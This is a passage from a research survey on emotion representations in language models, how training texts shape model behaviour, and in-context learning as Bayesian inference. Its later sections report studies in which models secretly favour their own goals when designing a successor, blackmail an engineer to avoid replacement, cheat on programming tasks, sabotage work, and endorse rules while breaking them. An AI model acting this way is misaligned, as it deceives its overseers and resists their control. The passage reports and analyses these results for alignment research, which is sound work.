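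| Model | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, input vectors only | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | 0.83 | at most 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | 0.76 | at most 0.45 |

Valence appears in all of these models, and a good deal of it is already present in the input vectors. "Afraid" and "scared" have almost parallel vectors before any layer has run. (Zhang and Zhong's classifiers did no better than chance at that stage, but they saw only the last token of each remark, whereas Hollowell averaged over most of a story.)

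Arousal is less dependable. In Gemma 2 27B it lines up with the second component only in the later layers, and only if the analysis includes all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. In the two smaller models, the correlation reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma but stayed below 0.21 with stories by Apertus. However, arousal is the one part of the arrangement that Gemma 2 27B's input vectors mostly lack, so the network's layers must contribute to it.

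Other groups have found similar arrangements using different methods. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that emotions are organised by valence and arousal. *Emotions Where Art Thou* uses rewritten sentences to find a low-dimensional emotion space that generalises to eight real datasets in five languages.

The arrangement shows that the vectors encode sensible relations between emotions, but it is weak evidence that the network does anything sophisticated with them. In *World Properties without World Models*, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. In a set of human-written comments, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym barely reduced performance. Banning the word "desperate" from a story therefore does little to rule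 out word-matching.

### Same words, different emotion

A better test changes what a prompt implies while keeping its wording almost the same. In one prompt, a user says they feel great because the Tylenol they took has stopped their pain, and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a dose of 1,000 mg, which is safe, with one of 8,000 mg, which can be fatal. The two versions differ by only one digit, and the user is cheerful in both.

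At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion between the two doses. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was especially large just before the reply. With a plainer prompt about back pain, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "afraid" vector rose and the "calm" vector fell as the dose increased. An average of the words in the prompt is unlikely to explain these differences, because it is nearly the same for both doses.

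The model may well have learned that the dose is dangerous from overdose warnings in which "8000", "mg" and "Tylenol" occur together. Even so, the fear depends on the combination rather than the tone of any one word, and the user's happy words do not cancel it out. The fear belongs to the situation, or to whoever is about to answer, rather than to the user.

The second test measures how long a word's effect lasts. A user says that their ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then describes a big anniversary party with live music in identical words. In the early layers, the two versions differ mostly at "hard" and "good". In the late layers, the difference continues through the description of the party, and the "happy" vector is much more active before the reply in the "really good" version. This test is weaker than the painkiller test, because "hard" and "good"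 have obvious tones that a network could carry forward. It does show that the late layers can represent the same sentence about live music differently depending on what came before.

Early and late layers also differed in how they handled negation. In the early layers, the vector for an emotion was active at the emotion word whether the user said they were feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, its activity had dropped to nearly zero in the negated version. The researchers also wrote sixteen passages in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them with a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while activity for the other person's emotion stayed low.

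This suggests that the early layers register the emotional associations of words, and the later layers determine which emotion matters in context. But the evidence comes from a handful of carefully written prompts, and the vectors are less clearly tied to emotion in ordinary documents. Hollowell found the token where each vector in Gemma peaked across 47,274 documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6% of the time.

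Many of these odd peaks fall on the digit in "NAME_1", a label that replaces a person's name in one collection of chats. The surrounding sentence often does describe someone's emotion, which explains some of the peaks. Sentiment gathers at names and commas in a similar way. Hollowell concludes that the vectors are good at finding emotional passages but poor at locating the emotion within them. It is therefore easy to read too much into a single highlighted word in a picture of a model's activations.

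### Keeping the user and the Assistant apart

In most conversations, the user's mood and the mood of a suitable reply are similar, so it is hard to tell which one a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, the user has put their entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, the user is bored about having to write another sales report.

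A chat model receives a conversation as a script, in which a label such as "Assistant:" marks where its reply should begin. The researchers read the vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of readings were barely correlated (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whether the user had lost a job or complained about a useless answer.

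They then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the vectors' readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon predicted this average better (correlation 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). The reply to the bored user began by saying that boring reports are still worth doing well. So the network represented something like the emotional tone of its answer before starting to write it.

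The comparison covers only eight messages, and it measures tone with the same vectors at both points rather than by asking readers how the replies sounded. Still, the result is consistent with how prediction works, because the words after the colon belong to a different speaker and so a different emotion helps to predict them.

To find out how the network separates the speakers, the researchers generated conversations in which the human and the AI each had a randomly chosen emotion. They used these to make four sets of vectors, representing each speaker's emotion during their own turns and during the other speaker's turns. The vectors for the human's emotion during the human's turns closely matched those for the AI's emotion during the AI's turns. Both sets were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking. Vectors for the same speaker did not match across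 turns, as they should have if the network had one set for the user and another for the Assistant.

The network distinguishes the current speaker from the other speaker, whoever they are. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers relabelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no set of emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, although they can't rule one out.

This result gives some support to the view that a model simulates characters and that a mood belongs to whoever is speaking. If post-training had given Claude its own emotions in a separate part of activation space, this experiment had a reasonable chance of finding them. The base version of Gemma, which has no Assistant to simulate, has a similar arrangement of emotions, so pretraining alone can produce one. Post-training changes how strongly the emotion vectors activate in Claude, but the network seems to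 represent the Assistant's emotions in basically the same way as a story character's.

### From emotions to preferences

A represented emotion matters more if it affects what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by having the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which included formatting data into tables and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They offered every pair in both orders, 4,032 choices in total, and compared how strongly the model favoured each option.

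They calculated an Elo score for each activity from these choices, as chess organisations do for players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting tables scored 1,374, and the fraud scored 583. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of its emotion vectors while it processed the description. An activity's score tended to be higher the more it activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower the more it activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

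That could be a kind of coincidence, since pleasant descriptions contain pleasant words and an assistant trained to be helpful will favour pleasant tasks. So the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities and left the other half alone. The steered activities gained 212 points on average with the "blissful" vector and lost 303 with the "hostile" one. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% of the time after losing 303.

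Any large disturbance to a network can change its answers, so it is useful to compare removing emotion directions with removing random ones. Khan and colleagues did this in their two Qwen models and found modest effects. After matching the size of the change, they found that removing all the emotion directions reduced accuracy at classifying tweets by 2.4 points more than removing random directions in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. The extra loss was even smaller for film reviews, and it wasn't statistically significant once they allowed for the number of comparisons. They conclude that their results don't establish a specifically emotional mechanism.

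The preference experiment is harder to explain as a general disturbance, because the effects of steering matched correlations measured beforehand. The researchers steered with 35 vectors. Those whose activity had correlated with high scores raised the scores, and those whose activity had correlated with low scores lowered them. The sizes of the effects also closely matched the strengths of the earlier correlations (r = 0.85).

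It's less clear what the steering changed. The researchers added each vector only while the model was reading the description of an activity, at a strength of 0.5, ten times the strength in the speed-test experiment. This may have made the activity seem hostile without putting the model itself in a hostile mood. The model also only answered questions about its choices and didn't have to carry out a task afterwards, so the experiment shows that emotion vectors affect what the model says it prefers.

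### Does the mood last?

Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion vectors "local" because they mostly track the emotion relevant to the current words rather than a lasting mood. When a user asked about a contract they had forgotten to attach, the "surprised" vector was almost inactive on the request but spiked in the model's reasoning when it noted the missing file. After Claude finishes writing a story, the vectors may go from tracking the character's emotions back to tracking the Assistant's.

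To look for a more lasting representation of emotion, the researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels a given emotion but hides it, talks about something neutral, writes a story or discusses other people. A classifier then learned to identify the emotion from the network's activations during the character's lines.

On dialogues it had not seen, the classifier picked the correct emotion out of fifteen 76% of the time when the character was hiding the emotion and 39% of the time when the topic was neutral, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues rather than anything general about hidden feelings.

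They did find a pattern for what they call deflected emotion, where a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke an emotion such as anger, as when the tenant politely thanks her landlord after he has sold her furniture. But the pattern only marks a line as a deflection, and is not a lasting record of her anger through the rest of the novel.

Zhang and Zhong seem at first to have found the opposite. They had two models reply to emotional remarks and trained a classifier to identify the user's original emotion from the model's activations at different points in the reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

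The two results are compatible, because the classifier was recovering what the user had felt, not a mood of the replier. A long reply to an angry person keeps explaining and soothing, and those words alone reveal a good deal about the message that prompted them. The test also used the same kind of remarks as the training, which is the condition under which the Claude classifier looked successful too. (The same study found that a one-line system prompt can change the tone of the replies, which is a matter of displayed mood.)

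A network can keep track of a character's mood without keeping it active throughout a text. In these models, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at each token retrieve information stored at earlier ones. The network can retrieve the fact that a character has been bereaved when it becomes relevant and leave it unused while she gives directions to the station. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting record of a character's emotion may exist in this retrievable form, or in a form that their linear methods can't detect.

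A language model can write three cheerful pages without a cheerful internal state that lasts throughout. The network may compute at every token that cheerfulness suits what comes next, partly because the text so far is cheerful. If so, the text largely sustains the mood, as a lasting internal state would in a person, and an abrupt change in the text can end it. If the Assistant is warm in every new conversation, the cause is more like a temperament than a mood, because the trained network tends to produce the same state whenever similar text appears.

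None of these experiments measures felt mood. The locality of the vectors doesn't settle whether the model feels anything, since Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that persistence should be expected of a system that can look up its past when needed. Their results do rule out reading the vectors simply as a gauge of the model's own feelings. The same "afraid" vector can activate for a character in a thriller, for a user with a burglar at the door, and for the Assistant about to answer that user, so an observer can't tell from its activity alone which of them, if any, is frightened.

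## What happens when the training texts are changed

In most work on emotion vectors, researchers studied the internals of models that were already trained. They can test more directly where a model's moods and aims come from by changing its training texts, keeping the rest of the training the same, and comparing the resulting models. They have varied the age of the texts, their tone, and how they portray AI systems.

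### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

Talkie's answers sound dated in outlook, and their phrasing would suit an old newspaper editorial. The AI news site The Decoder quotes several. In one, there will be no second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though the answer includes a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. In Talkie's description of 2026, iron railroads cross the continent and "winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London."

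It also forecasts steamships that link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the prediction was already out of date. A likely reason is that the training texts span a century. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, dates these texts from 1831 to 1930 and rates talkie as only modestly good at the style of a specified decade. On nineteenth-century passages, talkie tended to sound too modern, probably because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period. Training only on old text doesn't ensure that a model distinguishes between decades.

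Levine and colleagues filtered out training documents with anachronisms, but talkie still contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Its answers nevertheless rule out such a war. We would expect this if talkie continues a text as a writer of the period would, although it may just fail to retrieve those details.

Post-training introduced a different modern influence. To keep talkie from answering like a present-day chatbot, the researchers took their first example questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones it preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge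 that this kind of feedback makes the model less true to its period. After such training, a smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common in web articles.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives a rough measure of how tuning changed talkie. On text from before the model's cutoff, the base version had a loss of 1.138 bits per byte and the tuned version had 1.320, so tuning made it worse at predicting old writing. Some of that increase may not come from Claude, since training a model to answer questions can make it worse at continuing ordinary documents. Still, the base model is better evidence of what the old texts alone produce.

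The twin is less useful for studying manner than it could be. *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm's list of the project's models, lists it for controlled comparisons, but the published comparison covers knowledge, arithmetic and language understanding. The two sets of training texts also differ in more than age, since talkie's came from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on raw scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. The evidence that talkie has a period manner is convincing to read, but it is mostly quoted answers.

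Some researchers already use talkie as a stand-in for the past. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants question the model and then try to predict its answers to twelve moral questions, to understand a 1930 perspective. But the model's perspective comes from people who were published over the course of a century, and it differs from what the public thought in 1930.

### Labelling the tone

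Tone varies within any large collection of text, so developers can label it instead of choosing texts from one era. An early example was Salesforce's CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters. *CTRL* (2019) describes training it with control codes, which are short labels for properties such as a text's subject area or date. Users begin a prompt with the code for the kind of text they want. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used CTRL for comparison, prompting it with the code for reviews followed by a high or low rating to get positive or negative writing.

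The network with the sentiment neuron had to infer from the words alone whether a reviewer was pleased. If each training text starts with a rating, the network doesn't have to infer this and can learn directly how the later words depend on the rating.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens of text for toxicity, meaning rudeness, insults and threats. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on its score. They then trained a small network of 124 million parameters on the marked text and started its output with the "good" marker.

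The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a network trained on unmarked text, a roughly thirteenfold reduction. The network still learned from the offensive sentences, but it learned them as what follows a "bad" marker. In terms of the formula for latent authors, the marker shifts most of the probability to writers who don't insult people. Adding the markers only in a later round of fine-tuning worked much less well than using them from the start. (The classifier that assigned the markers also scored the results, so the network may have learned some of that classifier's blind spots.)

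In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a base model with 120 billion parameters, during midtraining, that AI systems may behave badly in a "quarantine" setting and behave normally elsewhere. A new token with no earlier associations marked the setting. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and system prompts but not this midtraining. Harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose, still carried over.

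However, prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. A label can tie a way of writing to a context, but the network also learns whatever else tends to occur in that context. The method didn't work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Telling the model in plain words during fine-tuning that it deliberately gives harmful advice was more effective at preventing bad advice.

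### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep some rude text in the training data even when a developer wants a polite model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

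As expected, base models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. But the results were surprising when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts and the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a treatment damages the model's general ability to predict language.

| Treatment | Clean text only: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
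|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The 4chan-trained model was less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under strong steering, and the weak steering did less damage. Steering helped most when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and helped less above that share.

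Li and colleagues explain this by how directions share space in a network. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For a concept with direction vᵢ, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

All the directions have length 1, so entanglement ranges from 0, for a direction at right angles to all the others, to 1, for one on the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, moving an activation 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model might start avoiding words like "tumour". In a toy network that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature dropped sharply when the researchers added more examples of it.

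The Olmo-1B study measured entanglement indirectly, by training classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of different parts of the network. In the model trained with 25% 4chan text, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and those for a few parts of the network became especially accurate. Steering acts on those few parts, so they may account for much of the benefit.

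The result doesn't hold equally for every method. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the toxicity scores were almost the same, at 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the one with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering also reduced the general ability of the 4chan-trained model more. The models were small and trained on no more than 26 billion tokens, so the best proportion of 4chan text for a large model could be quite different. Still, the hostile text made the base model display more hostility, and it also seems to have given the network a clearer representation of hostility, which later treatments could use.

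### Stories about AI systems

Training texts also contain expectations about how AI systems behave, from film plots about murderous computers to technical papers on deception. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a model answers as "an AI", and much of the writing about AIs describes them as misaligned, the model might behave that way too. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

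In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents described AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's. They were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, and explained why the AI made its choice.

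The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Language models had used 2,671 of these questions to write the synthetic documents. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to test whether the effect would generalise.

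The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The post-trained results are for prompts with no system prompt.

| Training text | Base: matched questions | Base: held-out questions | Post-trained: matched | Post-trained: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
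| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the held-out questions. The documents about misbehaving AIs had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others.

A model that guesses would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. So would a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. They report that the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position. Some of its 45% may reflect confusion about the format rather than an expectation that AIs misbehave. This makes the gap between 45% and 31% harder to interpret, but guessing can't explain the drop to 9%.

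It also can't explain the results when the researchers added the documents later in training. The base model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time when documents about misbehaving AIs appeared only in midtraining, and 74% of the time when they appeared in a final stage of one billion tokens. Documents about well-behaved AIs in that final stage lowered the rate to 1%. Evidently, only 500 million tokens of the right text at the end of training can greatly change a base model's predictions about how AIs behave, in either direction.

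The effect seems fairly specific. The four base models differed little on a questionnaire about the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. Training on old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, did much less to reduce misaligned choices. The successful documents described situations close to those in the questions. They may have taught the models what an AI does when it could deceive its developers, without making them nicer in general.

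#### The anomaly after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with well-behaved AIs in its training text remained the least misaligned, although its misalignment rate rose from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly covered abusive or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

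Strangely, the model trained on stories of misbehaving AIs (third row) ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that this resembles the 4chan result, in which early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

That can't be the whole explanation, because when the same kind of documents appeared only late in training, the misaligned rate after post-training was about 45%, well above that of the ordinary model. The model trained on them throughout had also become much less misaligned early in midtraining, before post-training began, even though the share of these documents hadn't changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain this. They trained only one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so some of the difference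 could be due to chance.

Post-training may also mask earlier expectations rather than erase them. A forum post, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards their misalignment rates from midtraining.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same amount about misbehaving ones. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering, without any safety training.

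The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action much more often.

The order mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. One test used real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deceptive replies. Another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone about to replace it. On five of the seven conversation tests, the two midtrained models scored about the same. The model trained on well-behaved AIs did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on misbehaving AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not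 differ significantly.

OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes helped. They suggest that training on texts about AI misbehaviour of either kind makes the subject more salient to the model, so it learns desirable behaviour more quickly during reinforcement learning. They call these early negative results and say that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

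### How much does this matter in practice?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had argued before either experiment that the effect would be minor. It had a stake in the question, because critics said that its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AIs deceive their developers, might teach later models to do the same. (Tice and colleagues' question about the successor comes from that scenario.)

The group's main argument is that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does. Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, despite being trained on so much text about killer robots, and it shares its developer's interest in animal welfare, an interest that most people who write on the internet don't have. Any one scenario is also a tiny part of a training set, and the group expects reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of training. In an Anthropic experiment the group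 discusses, researchers trained Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get a high score. Claude then cheated more, but the kinds of post-training that addressed its behaviour removed most of the increase.

Tice and colleagues' results don't contradict that last point, since the documents they added made up 1% of the training text, or billions of tokens. Their filtered model is a better test of the effect of ordinary writing about AI. After post-training, removing that writing lowered misaligned choices by about four points with no system prompt, and by about ten with a system prompt identifying the model as an AI assistant. This is a modest effect for text that makes up a tenth of the collection.

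The argument is weaker where post-training has gaps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a staged test. Most of those models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the email access and other tools that the test provided. The researchers concluded that the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. In a similar test about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Post-training had shaped that character less, and it seems to have kept more of the expectations learned in pretraining.

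To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI found hardly any lasting effect in the same kind of test.

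### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. OpenAI and Tice et al. find effects in the same direction when they use the same questions. Tice et al. didn't test their models on realistic agentic tasks, because the models were too small to do them. Their high success rate may show how well a model applies a training document to a question that closely resembles it.

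The amount of text is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues spread 5.5 billion over the whole of training, but adding just 500 million at the very end was enough to change Tice's models dramatically. The same amount might affect a larger model less, though, especially if it already chooses well on most of the questions. OpenAI's researchers think that documents added earlier might have a more lasting effect, but Tice's figures give this only weak support. After post-training, the misaligned rate was 13% when documents about good AIs appeared throughout training, 24% when they appeared only in midtraining, and 15% when they came last.

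The later training probably matters more. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI used a lot of it on tasks unrelated to safety. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as their documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a Charter, a set of rules for sharing out the work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. In new cases where the cheapest crew was not the one the Charter required, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

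When the researchers replaced just 164 of those examples with ones that put profit first, the figure fell to 13%. The documents had determined the outcome only while the examples were ambiguous. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a smaller model, the Charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

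This would explain much of the conflict. The later training used by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic supported what the documents had taught, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers regardless of what the model had read about AIs. But the two companies also used different documents. OpenAI's consisted mainly of scenarios, while Anthropic's explained a character and its reasons. No one has yet tested each set of documents with both kinds of later training.

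Baines and colleagues also found that the model trained on the 164 conflicting examples still endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as the model trained without them. In some of the reinforcement-learning runs, the smaller model quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

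## How a prompt selects among the voices a model has learned

Adding 4chan posts or stories about AIs to a training set changes which voices a network learns and how readily it produces each of them. A prompt acts as evidence about who is writing, which makes some of the learned voices more probable and others less so, without changing the network's weights. Bayes' rule describes how that evidence adds up.

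### Adding up the evidence

Call one voice v, say a gloomy diarist, and group every other voice the text might have under "not v". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

log [P(v | text) / P(not v | text)] = log [P(v) / P(not v)] + log [P(text | v) / P(text | not v)]

The left side, the posterior log odds, is the sum of the prior log odds and the evidence. The prior log odds depend on how common the diarist's voice is before any text is read. The evidence compares how likely the diarist is to write this text with how likely the other voices are. Log odds of zero mean even odds, and positive values favour the diarist.

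In the hotel review, the prior log odds of anger were 0. With natural logarithms, the demand for a refund adds 2.2, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. If the guest then writes a word in capitals, and capitals are three times as common in angry reviews, that adds 1.1, bringing the total to 3.3, or 96%.

Cues add up this neatly only if they are independent of one another once we know who is writing. Misspellings and missing capitals tend to occur together in anyone's hasty writing, so once we have seen the misspellings, the missing capitals add less evidence about who the writer is. Even a sentence that suits the diarist perfectly is no evidence for the diarist over a novelist if the novelist would be just as likely to write it.

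Suppose a voice is rare, with prior odds of 1 to 99, or log odds of −4.6. The prompt contains examples of how this voice answers questions. The voice is 3.3 times as likely as the alternatives to produce each example, so each one adds 1.2 to the log odds. The log odds reach zero, or even odds, after about four examples. If the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, so that N of them add 1.2 × √N, reaching zero takes about 15.

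| Probability of the voice | Examples, if each adds 1.2 | Examples, if evidence grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 4 |
| 27% | 3 | 9 |
| 55% | 4 | 16 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 93% | 6 | 36 |

Each example in the middle column provides the same amount of evidence, but the first raises the probability by 2 percentage points and the fourth by 28. The probability follows an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grows. A model's prediction is an average over possible authors, weighted by their probabilities, so the voice's typical words become more probable along the same curve. The voice may therefore seem to appear suddenly to someone adding examples one at a time.

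### Where the idea came from

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret it as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023).

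The explanation starts from the structure of documents. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a network that has identified a text as a biography can better predict the next item. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". On this account, the two examples indicated which kind of document GPT-3 was continuing, and it learned nothing new about nationalities from them.

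The prompt is a strange biography, though, because real ones don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps supply misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the right interpretation still wins as examples accumulate, provided that

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

for every wrong interpretation θ. Here θ* is the pattern behind the examples. KLⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-odds evidence that the jth token of an example gives for θ* over θ. The two terms on the right limit how misleading the start of each example and the separator between examples can be. Each example must therefore carry more genuine evidence than the joins can cancel.

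The proof covers documents generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. Small networks trained on such documents were more accurate when given more examples or longer ones. Their accuracy also depended on the documents having underlying patterns to infer. Like large language models, the networks were sensitive to the order of the examples.

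*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call the general idea the latent posterior model in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*. It holds exactly for an idealised network with unlimited data and capacity, trained on sequences that each come from one hidden source. Experiments have shown that it is a good approximation for artificial tasks such as fitting straight lines, but for real prompts it is a hypothesis to be tested.

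In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) reached a similar view by experimenting with GPT-3. They argued that a few examples can't teach a model French, so examples in a translation prompt must mainly locate a task the model has already learned. They described the model's probabilities, which cover all the ways any person might continue the text, as "a superposition of authors", and warned against picturing the model as one person reading the prompt. By 2022 some writers on AI safety were calling such a model a simulator, to distinguish it from the characters it produces.

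### A test with personas

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of the log-odds rule. It measures how many examples a model needs to adopt a persona, mainly using the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters.

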